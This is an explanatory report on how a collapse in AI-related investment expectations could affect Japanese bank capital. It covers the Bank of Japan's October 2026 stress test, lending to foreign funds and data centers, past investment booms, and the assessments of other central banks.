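About 9% of major banks' overseas lending was to foreign funds, according to the Bank's April report. If a tenth of those loans failed and the banks recovered nothing, they would lose about 0.9% of their overseas loans. That would reduce profits but probably would not, on its own, threaten a bank with a normal amount of capital.

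The 9% figure covers only the major banks' loans to funds, while the ¥126 trillion total also includes investments and money from other Japanese institutions.

In October the Bank found that loans to foreign funds and data centers were still not a large part of major banks' overseas lending. But it noted that the banks were concentrating on them, partly because these borrowers pay a wide margin over the basic interest rate. Lenders usually charge such margins on loans they consider riskier.

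Rapid growth can also make a group of loans look safer than it is, because new loans have had little time to fail. Suppose 4% of a bank's loans go bad two years after it makes them. If it had ¥25 billion of these loans two years ago and has ¥100 billion now, only ¥1 billion has gone bad so far. The failure rate looks like 1%, although the bank should expect 4% of the newer loans to fail too.

Banks in other countries are also lending more to non-banks. Their cross-border lending to US non-banks grew by $157 billion in the third quarter of 2025, the second-largest quarterly rise in more than five years, according to Risk.net's *第3四半期における米国の越境信用拡大は、ノンバンク金融機関が主導している*. If a fund borrows from several banks and one cuts its credit line, the fund could be forced into asset sales that hurt the other banks.

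The IMF compares banks' exposure to non-banks with their capital, which is a more useful measure of size than the share of overseas loans. At many banks in the United States and the euro area, this exposure is larger than their Tier 1 capital, a slightly broader measure than CET1. That doesn't mean they are likely to lose all of it, but even a modest percentage loss could use up a meaningful part of their capital.

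### What individual loan records show

The FSA and the Bank of Japan jointly collect records of individual loans. FSA (2026), an analysis published in July, used them to study eight major banks' lending to companies abroad between March and December 2025. The amount lent grew even after the FSA adjusted for exchange rates, while the number of borrowers stayed about the same, so the average borrower owed more.

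At the end of 2025, borrowers in the United States accounted for 36.3% of the banks' overseas lending. By industry, financial companies accounted for 35.7%, manufacturers 13.4%, and electricity, gas, heat and water companies 12.8%. The banks rated 97.8% of their overseas loans, by value, as normal, their healthiest category, compared with 97.6% of domestic loans.

These ratings are good evidence that few overseas borrowers were in trouble in 2025, but they show less about how borrowers would fare in an AI shock, because the records cover only four quarters and none included such a shock. A fund's rating also depends partly on what its assets are worth, and the values of private assets are slow to change.

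The industry figures don't list investment funds or AI separately. The 35.7% for finance covers investment funds, foreign banks and Japanese banks' own overseas subsidiaries, and the FSA thinks loans to banks and those subsidiaries account for much of it. AI-related borrowers are spread across other categories. For example, a power company building a plant for data centers counts as a utility, and a chip maker counts as a manufacturer.

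The analysis also leaves out loans that the banks make through their foreign subsidiaries, but it includes loans to the foreign subsidiaries of Japanese companies. When the FSA traced borrowers to their ultimate parent companies, the US share fell to 27.2%, and Japanese-owned groups accounted for 23.2% of the "overseas" lending.

North and Latin America together account for about 48% of the loans in this analysis, compared with 68% of fund lending in the FSA's monitoring report. Although the figures come from different dates and groups of banks, the gap is wide enough to suggest that trouble in the US would affect fund lending more than other overseas loans.

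Short terms on dollar loans also help the banks. The median dollar loan in the records has a term of less than a year, compared with five years for domestic loans. If dollars become expensive, banks can soon charge more or decline to renew. But if many banks decline at once, their borrowers may have to sell assets to repay them.

### What head offices do not know

The Tokyo bank in the data center example knows how much it has lent to the fund but may not know how much the fund owes to others. If the fund had borrowed another $200 million from a second bank on equal terms, and taken only $300 million from investors, the Tokyo bank would start to lose money once the building sold for less than $500 million, rather than $300 million. The fund's investors may also have borrowed the money they put in, and that debt would not appear on the fund's balance sheet.

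The FSA found similar gaps inside the banks. They generally have good records of the funds they lend to, and they add up their loans to funds run by the same firm, or sponsor. But their head offices in Japan know only the broad type of assets the funds own, such as real estate or infrastructure. Only the overseas offices have the names and industries of the individual companies. A head office might therefore know that a fund owns infrastructure, but not that it owns data centers that all have the same tenant.

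The Bank wants lenders to watch the quality of these loans as the lending expands. The FSA, more specifically, wants head offices to lead risk assessment across the whole group, with better data on sponsors and on what the funds own. It also warns banks not to rely too heavily on a sponsor's fame or past results, and asks them to keep checking whether investors are putting money into its funds or taking it out.

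The FSA also wants stress tests that reflect banks' "interconnectedness" with non-banks. Most of the major banks still test each type of fund loan separately, although a fall in private asset values or a wave of withdrawals could hit several types at once.

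## The stress test: what a fall in AI expectations would do to bank capital

The Bank of Japan uses its macro stress test to estimate how much Japanese banks would lose in a crash. In October 2026 it simulated a crash in which oil prices and interest rates rose, investors lost confidence in AI profits, and non-banks made the crash worse by selling. Internationally active banks lost the most capital, but on average they still had more than the rules require.

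### From a scenario to a capital ratio

A stress test starts with a scenario, an invented path for the economy and markets. The tester then estimates "losses, revenues, expenses, and resulting capital levels" along that path, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*.

The Bank of Japan chooses parts of the path itself, such as the rise in interest rates. To estimate how far GDP would fall, it uses an econometric model, a set of equations based on how the economy behaved in the past. It then works out what banks would earn. Higher rates increase both the interest banks receive on some loans and what they pay for funding.

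The Bank of Japan next estimates banks' loan losses. The loss on a group of loans is the amount lent, times the share that defaults, times the share of the defaulted amount that the bank can't recover. If a bank has lent ¥500 billion, 3% of it defaults and the bank recovers 40% of the defaulted amount, the bank loses ¥9 billion. The Bank of Japan also revalues the shares, bonds and funds that banks own, using the prices in the scenario.

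Finally, it divides the remaining capital by risk-weighted assets. These can grow in a recession even if a bank makes no new loans, because large banks have to give a loan more weight when the borrower becomes more likely to default.

The table follows an invented bank through these steps. Amounts are in billions of yen and leave out tax.

| | Baseline | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 120 | 120 |
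| Profit before loan losses | +30 | +20 |
| Loan losses | −5 | −25 |
| Change in value of securities | 0 | −20 |
| Dividends | −10 | −5 |
| Capital at the end | 135 | 90 |
| Risk-weighted assets at the end | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Capital ratio at the end | 13.5% | 8.6% |

Under stress, the bank ends up with ¥45 billion less capital than in the baseline, even though it saves ¥5 billion by cutting its dividend. Growth in risk-weighted assets also lowers the ratio, which would have been 9.0% without that growth.

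The IMF used scenarios in much the same way when it reviewed Japan's financial system. Its *Financial Sector Assessment Program-Technical Note on Systemic Risk Analysis and Stress Testing* (2024) found the system broadly resilient, but susceptible to market risk, shortages of foreign currency, and losses on its large holdings of Japanese and foreign securities. IMF staff put particular effort into collecting data on those securities, including the contracts that protect banks against changes in interest rates. Such contracts can greatly change how much a bank loses on the same bonds.

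The IMF also wanted the Japanese authorities to improve their analysis of system-wide risks. The main change in the October 2026 test, the addition of selling by non-banks, is a step toward that.

### Three paths to March 2029

The Bank used three scenarios, each running to the end of fiscal 2028, in March 2029. The baseline follows ordinary market forecasts. In the second, markets fall as far as they did after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, and the Japanese and foreign economies deteriorate badly.

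The Bank calls its third scenario "foreign interest rates plus." In it, a geopolitical crisis raises oil prices and the general price level worldwide, which pushes up foreign interest rates and slows foreign economies. Investors also begin to expect less profit from AI, and non-banks in Japan and abroad amplify that shock as they adjust their holdings. None of the three scenarios includes a cyberattack.

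春夏冬 lists the main assumptions in the third scenario and how the Bank arrived at them:

| Variable | Largest gap from baseline | How the Bank set it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term interest rates in Japan and the US | About +1.5 percentage points | Same rise as in April |
| US share prices | About −50% | For AI-related shares, the fall after the dot-com bubble |
| Japanese share prices | About −40% | Same method |
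| Credit spread on US companies rated BBB | About +1,100 basis points | About 600 more than in April, because of selling by non-banks |
| Fund prices | About −35% | Calculated from the assumed prices of related assets |
| Real GDP | US −5%, Asia −7%, Japan −4% (all approximate) | Econometric model |

These are gaps from the baseline, not falls from today's level. Suppose US GDP is 100 now and would grow to 104 in two years on the baseline. A 5% gap would put it at 98.8, slightly below today's level. If a share index would rise from 100 to 110 on the baseline, a 50% gap would put it at 55, a fall of 45% from today. The largest gaps may occur at different times.

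The assumed fall in share prices depends on how much of the market consists of AI companies. In a hypothetical index where AI shares make up 40% of the value, a 75% fall in AI shares and a one-third fall in all other shares would lower the index by 50%. If AI shares had grown to half of the index before the crash, the same falls would lower it by 54%. A long rally in AI shares therefore makes a test based on the same dot-com comparison more severe each time the Bank repeats it.

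Asia has the deepest fall in GDP, which fits with the region's dependence on orders for AI hardware.

### What changed since April

FXStreet (2026), quoting an analysis by the US bank BNY, describes the compound shock in the April test as a mix of geopolitical risks, higher oil prices, weaker AI expectations and rising interest rates. The October test added selling by non-banks.

The effect of that selling is clearest in the credit spread, the extra interest a company pays over a safe government bond. Many large companies are rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating. In April, the Bank assumed that the spread for BBB companies would rise by roughly 500 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In October, it assumed a rise of 1,100, and more than half of that comes from non-banks.

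A five-year bond of this kind that cost a bank $100 and pays 5.5% a year would be worth about $81 if its yield rose by 5 percentage points, and about $64 if it rose by 11. The companies would also pay more interest on new loans. Annual interest on $1 billion of debt would rise from $55 million at 5.5% to $165 million at 16.5%, which many companies with a BBB rating could not afford for long.

The October assumption is harsh by historical standards. On a widely used index, the total spread on US BBB bonds peaked at around 8 percentage points in late 2008, which is less than the *increase* the Bank assumed.

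It is hard to tell whether 600 basis points is the right amount to add for non-banks. These funds are much larger than they were in 2008, and nobody has seen how they behave at this size in a long crash. But pension funds and insurers that have not borrowed can wait for a bond to mature, and some of them would probably buy at such high yields. The figure is best read as a deliberately severe guess, and it makes the October test tougher than the April one.

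### The results

EconoTimes gives the average capital ratios at the end of fiscal 2028 under the baseline scenario and the foreign interest rates plus scenario. Shinkin banks are cooperative regional banks that serve local households and small firms.

| Type of bank | Baseline | Stress | Difference | Required minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally active banks | 12.8% | 8.9% | 3.9 points | 4.5%, plus a 2.5% buffer |
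| Domestic banks, excluding shinkin banks | 10.4% | 8.8% | 1.6 points | 4% |
| Shinkin banks | 14.0% | 13.2% | 0.8 points | 4% |

The crisis-sized correction also left capital ratios below the baseline for every type of bank, but above the required levels. According to 春夏冬, average ratios stayed above those levels throughout the test, not only at its end. A bank's capital ratio can reach its lowest point after a year or two and then recover, so a figure for March 2029 alone would not show the low point.

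The Bank gave two reasons for the result. Banks have built up more capital since the 2008 crisis, and the companies that borrow from them are mostly in good financial health. Other findings in the Bank's report support the second reason. A growing number of Japanese companies have, in effect, no debt, and heavily indebted ones are slowly becoming better able to pay the interest. But the least profitable small firms are still losing money and would enter a recession with little to fall back on.

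Households have some protection too. Most mortgages in Japan have variable rates, so payments rise with interest rates, but many lenders check that a borrower could afford a rate 2 to 3 percentage points above the one offered. That check is based on the borrower's income when they apply, which a recession could later reduce.

The baseline figures are projections too. If the economy does worse than markets expect, even without a crash, banks' capital ratios will be below 12.8% before any shock, and one of the same size would take them below 8.9%.

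### How close is 8.9% to the limit?

The 8.9% for internationally active banks is a CET1 ratio. According to an FSA overview of the capital rules, a bank whose ratio falls below the 4.5% minimum must take corrective action, such as submitting a plan to improve its management or raise capital. A bank that is above the minimum but has used some of its 2.5% buffer can continue doing business but faces limits on dividends and similar payments.

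The average bank in the test is therefore 4.4 percentage points above the minimum and 1.9 points above the level where dividend limits begin.

The largest banks have less room. International rules require an additional buffer from banks whose failure could damage the global financial system, including MUFG, SMFG and Mizuho. In recent years, this buffer has been 1.5 percentage points for MUFG and 1 point for the other two, so their dividend limits would begin at 8.5% and 8.0%. If each bank had exactly the average ratio under stress, MUFG would be 0.4 points above its limit and the others 0.9 points above theirs. Some countries also require extra capital against loans made there, which could reduce these margins slightly.

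An internationally active bank also needs total capital of at least 8%, or 10.5% with the buffer. It can meet part of that requirement with preferred shares and certain long-term bonds that absorb losses, in addition to CET1. A bank with 8.9% in CET1 would need another 1.6 points from these sources to reach 10.5%. Investors usually demand higher interest on such bonds in a crisis, so a bank would do well to have issued them beforehand.

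Regulators created the buffers for bad times, so a bank that used part of its buffer in a crash like this would not have failed the test. It would still be solvent and could still lend. But banks dislike cutting dividends because shareholders take a cut as a sign of trouble, and some might lend less to avoid one.

Domestic banks end the test 4.8 percentage points above their minimum, and shinkin banks end it 9.2 points above theirs. These margins are based on a different kind of ratio, so although they look much more comfortable, they are not directly comparable.

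### Why internationally active banks lose most

Part of the reason is that the banks earn less on overseas loans in the scenario, because foreign currency becomes more expensive to borrow.

Banks also lose more on overseas loans, with the largest increase in Asia, where a large share of borrowers are manufacturers that depend on AI. The Bank of Japan added losses on lending to foreign private credit funds and to data centers.

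Losses on loans within Japan affect all three types of bank. In an ordinary recession, interest rates fall and borrowers save on interest payments, which keeps some of them out of bankruptcy. In this scenario, rates stay high while expensive oil reduces company profits. Loan losses in Japan therefore grow more than in the crisis-sized correction, even though that one is modeled on the worst financial crisis in decades.

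The remaining reason is that only internationally active banks count paper losses in their capital ratios, and in this scenario share and bond prices fall together. Suppose an internationally active bank and a domestic bank each have ¥100 billion of capital, ¥1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and the same securities, which lose ¥20 billion in value. The internationally active bank's ratio drops from 10% to 8%, while the domestic bank's stays at 10%, even though both have lost the same amount.

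The difference between 3.9 points and 1.6 points therefore overstates how much safer the domestic banks are. The 8.9% and 8.8% results also cannot be compared directly, because only the 8.9% includes this kind of loss.

### How much of the loss comes from AI?

The 3.9 points reflect the combined effect of weaker AI profits, an oil shock, higher interest rates and selling by non-banks, and the published ratios do not separate them. To isolate the effect of AI, the Bank would have to run the same test without the weaker AI profits and publish both results. Comparing October's ratios with April's would not isolate it, because banks' capital and the market forecasts also changed between the two tests.

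The combination matters because each shock changes how much damage the others do. In the next example, a bank owns ¥10 billion of shares and ¥30 billion of ten-year bonds that pay 2.5% a year. In an AI crash without an oil shock, shares fall by 40% and interest rates might fall by 1 percentage point as the economy weakens. When the shocks are combined, shares fall by the same amount but interest rates rise by 1.5 points.

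| | AI crash alone | AI crash with oil shock |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | −¥4.0 billion | −¥4.0 billion |
| Bonds | +¥2.8 billion | −¥3.6 billion |
| Total | −¥1.2 billion | −¥7.6 billion |

Shares fall by the same amount in the combined case, but the total loss is about six times as large. Japanese banks would probably lose much less than 3.9 points from an AI crash alone, at least if interest rates fell. Rates would probably fall, but higher inflation from another cause could keep central banks from cutting them.

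Scaling the result up or down is also risky. Half the shock would not necessarily cause half the losses, because a bank may lose nothing until other investors have absorbed the first losses. In the earlier data center example, the Tokyo bank lost nothing when the building sold for $450 million but lost $50 million when it sold for $250 million. In the same way, a crash somewhat worse than the Bank's scenario could cause disproportionately large losses on loans to funds, and a single stress result cannot show how severe a crash would have to be for that to happen.

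### Paper losses outside the ratio

Domestic banks leave paper losses out of their ratios, which could have been the only reason they passed the test. The Bank therefore repeated the calculation with gains and losses on securities included for all banks, and found that average capital ratios were still above the required levels.

This check also covers bond losses that the large banks' capital ratios can leave out. Banks hold bonds in two main accounting categories. Bonds that a bank might sell are "available for sale", and their value in the accounts moves with the market. Bonds that it intends to keep until the issuer repays them are "held to maturity" and stay in the accounts at close to their original cost. When yields rise by 1.5 percentage points, a new ten-year bond that pays 2.5% loses about 12% of its market value. This reduces an internationally active bank's capital ratio only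 if the bond is available for sale.

Pande and Endo (2026), in *Rising Yield Curve Pressures and Banks Resilience*, used individual banks' financial statements to study how the banks had responded to rising rates. They found that the major Japanese banking groups had reduced their total bond holdings only slightly, but had clearly shifted from bonds available for sale to bonds held to maturity. This shift makes their capital ratios steadier, but it doesn't make the bonds any less sensitive to interest rates.

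Leaving such losses out is reasonable if the bank can hold its government bonds until they mature, because it then gets all its money back, whatever the price did in the meantime. But if depositors withdraw their money, the bank may have to sell the bonds early at a loss. Silicon Valley Bank in California collapsed in March 2023 after it sold bonds at a loss and its depositors rushed to take their money out.

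According to 春夏冬, many of the regional Japanese lenders that are more vulnerable to higher rates have also sold yen bonds or moved to bonds that mature sooner, which reduces their risk. When yields rise by 1.5 percentage points, a three-year bond paying 2.5% loses about 4% of its value, a third as much as the ten-year bond.

A separate test by AMRO supports the Bank's conclusion about interest rates, but not about AI, which the test did not cover. AMRO looked at the economic value of equity, which is the present value of the money a bank can expect from its assets minus the present value of what it will have to pay out. Accounting categories do not affect this measure. Higher interest rates generally reduced it, but by less than a few years ago, because Japanese banks had managed their assets and debts more actively. AMRO also found that banks had become better able to cope when long-term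 rates rise more than short-term ones.

### One weak bank in a healthy average

All of the Bank's published ratios are averages. If nine of ten equal-sized banks have a ratio of 9.4% and the tenth has 4.4%, the average is 8.9%, the same as the result for internationally active banks, even though the tenth bank is below its legal minimum.

Japanese banks differ widely in their exposure to interest rates. Norinchukin Bank, which invests money for farming and fishing cooperatives, would have been hit hardest among the major banks if all interest rates had risen together, according to Risk.net's *日本の銀行の中で、農林中央金庫がEVEにおける金利上昇の影響を最も受けやすい立場に*. Based on its position at the end of March 2025, the economic value of its equity would have dropped by ¥1.53 trillion, or 29.9% of its Tier 1 capital. International guidelines suggest that supervisors look more closely at any bank that would lose over 15%.

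Norinchukin is unusual in holding far more securities than ordinary loans, and it may have reduced its risk since then. Its case still shows how much one institution can differ from the rest.

The Bank has pointed out such differences before. In its report after the August 2024 market crash, it noted that several banks had high interest rate risk. It also thought more banks might need time to rebuild their capital after a shock, since many were earning less from their core business than in the past, according to MNI's *BOJ FSR Warns Of High Rates Impact On Banks*. Core profits have since improved for every type of bank, so most should now be able to recover faster.

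The US Federal Reserve publishes stress test results for each large bank by name, so investors can see which bank came closest to its limit. The Bank of Japan publishes results by type of bank, which suits its aim of judging the system as a whole and avoids starting a run on a lender that does badly in a hypothetical crash. But outsiders can't tell whether most of the internationally active banks are close to 8.9% or vary widely.

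A weak bank's losses can spread beyond its shareholders because other banks lend to it and own similar assets. Depositors elsewhere may also start to wonder whether their own bank is safe.

### Runs, lending cuts and hidden losses

A bank can fail while it still has enough capital if it runs out of cash. The stress test treats this risk mainly as a rise in the cost of foreign currency, which reduces profits, but a run is more abrupt. Suppose a bank has to replace $20 billion of short-term dollar funding. Paying 1 percentage point more would cost it $200 million over a year. If no one will lend to it and it has to sell $20 billion of assets at a 5% discount, it loses $1 billion at once.

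The Bank looks at funding as well as capital. In April, it judged that Japanese banks had stable enough funding to withstand severe stress, according to the analysis that FXStreet quotes. Since 2015, rules have also required internationally active banks to keep enough cash and easily sold assets to cover a month of heavy withdrawals. But the IMF named foreign currency as a weak spot in 2024. Domestic deposits may also be getting less stable. The number of transfers per ordinary account has been rising, and the Bank warned in October that mobile services have made it cheaper and easier for customers to move their money.

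Cuts in lending could worsen the recession. A bank with ¥65 billion of capital and ¥1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 6.5%, so it is using part of its capital buffer. To get back to 7% without raising new capital, it would have to shrink those assets by about 7%. If many banks did that at once, even healthy companies would struggle to renew their loans. Some would cut jobs or go bankrupt, and the banks would face a second round of losses.

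The Bank's long-standing stress-test model includes a loop of this kind, in which weaker capital leads to less lending and lower GDP. The strength of the loop is uncertain because the model's equations come from past data, and large Japanese banks have rarely been close to their present limits, so there is little evidence of how sharply they would cut lending. In the October scenario, the average bank does not draw on its capital buffer, which suggests a moderate effect. A group of weaker banks, or a few very large ones with higher limits, could react more strongly than that average implies.

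Losses through opaque funds are the hardest to judge. The October test includes losses on loans to private credit funds and data centers, and a rough calculation shows how far it would have to underestimate them to change the result. A hypothetical bank with ¥100 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a margin of 1.9 percentage points over the buffer could lose another ¥1.9 trillion before its capital fell to the buffer. If it had ¥10 trillion of loans to funds and data centers, that would be 19% of those loans, on top of the losses the test already assumes.

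That would be an extreme loss for a varied group of loans on which the funds' investors lose money before the bank does. It is more plausible if many of the funds own data centers with the same few tenants, or have borrowed elsewhere without the bank knowing. Given the gaps the FSA found in head offices' records, a bank might also list a fund full of data centers simply as "infrastructure", and even a well-built stress test could then apply the loss rate for assets such as toll roads to the fund's loan.

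## Past booms and other authorities' analyses

In its stress test, the Bank of Japan modeled the fall in AI shares on the dot-com crash, when internet and telecom shares collapsed between 2000 and 2002. Earlier booms can also help explain why some crashes ruin banks while others mainly hurt shareholders.

### Four booms that ended in recession

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS)'s *Annual Economic Report 2026* compares the AI boom with four earlier ones: canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the internet in the late 1990s. Each began with a genuine breakthrough and attracted capital "in excess of what commercial returns could ultimately justify". Each ended when investment fell, causing a recession.

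The five largest hyperscalers are set to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026, and the BIS thinks competition partly explains this. Companies may believe that only a few will end up with most of the market. Suppose three companies compete for a prize worth $300 billion, and each thinks it has a 50% chance of winning. Spending $120 billion looks sensible to each company, but together they spend $360 billion, which is more than the prize is worth.

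In a BIS model of such a contest, the industry's total gain shrinks as spending rises. That gain can become a loss if AI proves only half as productive as expected and some investors withdraw their money. Shortages of electricity and chips could make the overspending worse, because companies sign long contracts to secure supplies and remain bound by them if demand is lower than expected.

The four precedents show that a useful technology can still be a bad investment, but they can't show how likely a bust is, because the BIS chose booms that had ended in one. To estimate the odds, the BIS would also need to count the investment booms that faded without a recession.

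The BIS graph measures how many times investment multiplied from its low point before each boom, so it is better evidence of the AI boom's speed than of its size relative to the economy. For example, investment that grows from $50 billion to $200 billion quadruples, while investment that grows from $500 billion to $1 trillion only doubles, even though it increases by more than three times as much. Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) nevertheless took the comparison to mean that the AI boom had "dwarfed" the spread of railways and the internet.

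### Similar falls in shares, very different damage

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. It did not regain its peak until 2015. The broader S&P 500 fell much less, and its losses in the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis were not far apart:

| | Dot-com crash | 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49% | 57% |
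| Time from peak to low | About 31 months | About 17 months |
| Highest US unemployment rate | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| US bank failures | 18 in 2001–2003 | 322 in 2008–2010 |

Shareholders funded most of the internet companies, many of which had no profits and could not have borrowed much. The telecom companies that laid fiber-optic cable borrowed far more, largely by selling bonds to investors such as insurers and pension funds. The failure of one of them, WorldCom, in July 2002 was then the largest bankruptcy in US history, but its shareholders and bondholders bore most of the losses.

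American banks lost money on telecom loans too, but most of their other borrowers kept paying. House prices went on rising, and the Federal Reserve cut its policy rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001.

In 2008 the losses were on mortgages, which banks had made, bought or financed, often with money they had to repay within weeks. An investor who buys $100 of shares with savings and loses $78 is much poorer but can't go bankrupt because of it. A 4% loss wipes out a bank that owns $100 of mortgage bonds and has $4 of capital, and the people who lent it the other $96 have good reason to want their money back.

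Subprime mortgages, the loans to riskier borrowers that set off the 2008 financial crisis, came to roughly $1.3 trillion in 2007. The dot-com crash had erased about $5 trillion of Nasdaq market value. The mortgages did more damage, despite the smaller sum, because so many of the losses fell on institutions that had borrowed heavily. The two cases also differ in other ways. Falling house prices would have hurt households even if the banks had been healthy, and part of the fall in shares in 2008 resulted from the banking crisis.

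Japanese banks had a much harder time after the dot-com crash than American ones. The Nikkei 225 fell by about 63% between April 2000 and April 2003. The banks owned large amounts of shares in their corporate customers and were still writing off bad loans from the 1980s land bubble. In late 2002 the Bank of Japan began buying shares from banks to protect them from further falls. The next year, the government put almost ¥2 trillion into Resona Bank.

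Japanese banks now have more capital and own fewer shares in their customers, so the same fall in share prices would probably do less harm. But their experience is a reason not to assume that a share crash is safe for banks just because American banks survived one.

### What today's financing resembles

As in the dot-com boom, suppliers in the AI boom help to finance their own customers. Lucent, an American maker of telecom equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans by 2000, and it lost heavily when some of them failed.

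Today's arrangements are much larger. IMF staff reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023 (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If an AI developer in such a deal got into trouble, a chip maker could lose both its investment in the developer and the sales it expected. Loans that depended on those sales would then be less likely to be repaid.

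The AI buildout resembles 2008 in that companies have made commitments that do not appear as debt. In *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve found about $3 trillion of these commitments. They include leases, contracts and guarantees at seven companies, and have grown faster than those companies' debt. According to 信報財經新聞, the total also includes some infrastructure debt.

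The $3 trillion is a total of commitments, not an estimate of losses. A company that signs a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year has committed $15 billion, but it pays gradually and uses the building in the meantime. The commitment becomes a problem if the company no longer needs the building and can't get out of the lease.

In *美联储重磅报告：“AI热”正推高资产估值*, Cailian Press (2026) likened circular financing to the debt that companies kept off their balance sheets before the 2008 crisis. In December 2007, for example, Citigroup took on $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had set up, which could no longer easily borrow. A hyperscaler with large profits can more easily keep a promise to support such vehicles than Citigroup could, because Citigroup had little capital to spare.

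According to 信報財經新聞, the Fed considered both that large companies might absorb the losses and protect the rest of the financial system, and that they might be far more exposed than their balance sheets suggest. The outcome depends partly on how many guarantees come due at once.

Poor disclosure is another similarity. In 2008, banks stopped lending to one another partly because they could not tell who had the losses. In the AI boom, the BIS warned, borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. If two lenders each rely on the same $100 million of chips and the borrower fails, selling the chips can't repay both in full. Many data center leases also have exit clauses, so a tenant may be able to leave before the developer has repaid its loans.

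One important difference between AI financing and the borrowing before the 2008 crisis is that few households have borrowed to build data centers. Millions of households had borrowed against their homes by 2008, and many lost both their homes and their savings in the crisis.

### The newest official assessments

The Federal Reserve published its latest stability report on November 13, 2026. The report covered asset prices, borrowing by companies and households, debt within the financial sector, and the risk that lenders suddenly withdraw funding. It found that borrowing for advanced computing had grown from less than 6% of investment-grade bond sales by non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026, according to 樊. More than $1.1 trillion of this public debt was outstanding in October. Investment in the current cycle may soon grow faster than it did in the telecom boom of the 1990s.

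The Fed also estimated that the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of AI exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The total covers technology companies, data center developers, special-purpose borrowers, private credit vehicles and utilities. A utility would still have other customers if AI profits fell short, so only part of the $1 trillion depends on those profits. The Japanese authorities have not published a comparable figure for their own banks.

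In a survey of market participants that accompanies the Fed's report, the share who named AI as a leading risk rose from 9% in spring 2025 to 30% that autumn, then to 50% in spring 2026 and 87% in autumn 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* (2026) shows that the spring 2026 survey had only 20 respondents, so 50% was ten people. Respondents named the shocks that would do the most harm if they happened, not the most likely ones. The AI category covers cyberattacks as well as share prices and debt.

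The IMF named three growing risks in October: an AI-driven fall in markets, a sharper rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. According to 耿 and 刘 (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, the IMF thought these would not necessarily threaten stability on their own, but could if weaknesses in the financial system amplified them. The Bank of Japan reasons similarly about sales by non-banks.

Global banks remained resilient overall in the IMF's stress test, but banks with 22% of global banking assets fell below their required capital ratios. The share was 18% a year earlier, Vamvakidis and Wu report. The Bank of Japan publishes only averages, while the IMF shows how much of the banking system would fall short. But the IMF tests banks worldwide against a broad adverse scenario, so 22% is not the share that an AI crash would endanger, in Japan or elsewhere.

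The European Central Bank looked at investors as well as banks. Its November review found that AI companies were selling bonds in euros to cover their funding needs, which exposes euro area investors directly to a sudden fall in AI valuations, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). The ECB judged banks well placed to absorb shocks. It was more worried about some non-banks, which have less developed system-wide protections, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026).

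The ECB also thinks cheaper AI models could undermine profit expectations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26. It expects AI-related bond sales by hyperscalers to more than double this year to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bond sales by investment-grade companies, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

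The Bank of England's 8% and the Fed's 31% are compatible because the Fed counts borrowing by the whole advanced computing industry, while the Bank of England counts only borrowing by hyperscalers. The Fed also leaves banks and other financial companies out of the total, which makes AI's share larger.

### Agreement on funds, disagreement on urgency

All four authorities share the Bank of Japan's concern about non-banks and about how much investors expect AI companies to earn. They differ on how an AI shock would spread. The Bank of Japan is most concerned about foreign funds that sell Japanese assets or fail to repay Japanese banks. The Fed concentrates on debt and guarantees that link large American companies to smaller ones, and the ECB focuses on Europeans who own American technology shares and AI bonds.

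The Bank of England is the most worried about several problems arriving together. It believes links created by AI financing make it "increasingly likely" that stress in one area will spread to another, whereas the Bank of Japan said only that its own chain of events could happen. Timing may explain some of this difference, since the Bank of Japan mostly used information from before October, while the Bank of England had seen "repeated swings" in expectations for AI earnings.

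The authorities also propose different measures. The IMF favors limits on borrowing in AI and private credit, including extra capital requirements for banks that lend to those sectors. The Bank of Japan made a much milder request, asking banks to closely monitor the quality of such loans.

Recent events support part of the warning about funds. The Bank of England reports that hedge fund sales contributed to a rise in French government bond yields but had only limited effects on other countries' bonds. Funds can therefore make a fall in bond prices worse without spreading it much across borders. A crash in AI shares could spread more widely because investors around the world own the same companies.

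### How independent are the warnings?

The five institutions that reached similar conclusions work together closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had worked alone. The Bank of Japan, the Fed, the ECB and the Bank of England all belong to the BIS. Statement's *Is the AI Boom Heading for a Dotcom-Style Bust?* points out that the BIS houses the secretariats of the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee, where officials coordinate their work on financial risks and bank rules.

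The authorities also use some of the same data and research. To estimate the size of a popular hedge fund trade, the IMF used figures from two US government agencies and cited work by the Financial Stability Board. The BIS based its estimates of circular financing on multi-year commitments that companies had announced by April 2026, using sources such as Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal*. If companies spend less than they announced, every estimate that relies on those announcements will be too high.

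The authorities' evidence on bank lending is more independent than their evidence on share valuations, for which they all rely on much the same prices and profit forecasts. The Fed can see American banks' loans, and the Bank of Japan and the FSA collect records from Japanese banks. An error in one country's loan records would not appear in the other's. The repeated warnings therefore strengthen the case that banks are exposed to AI more than the case that AI shares are too expensive.

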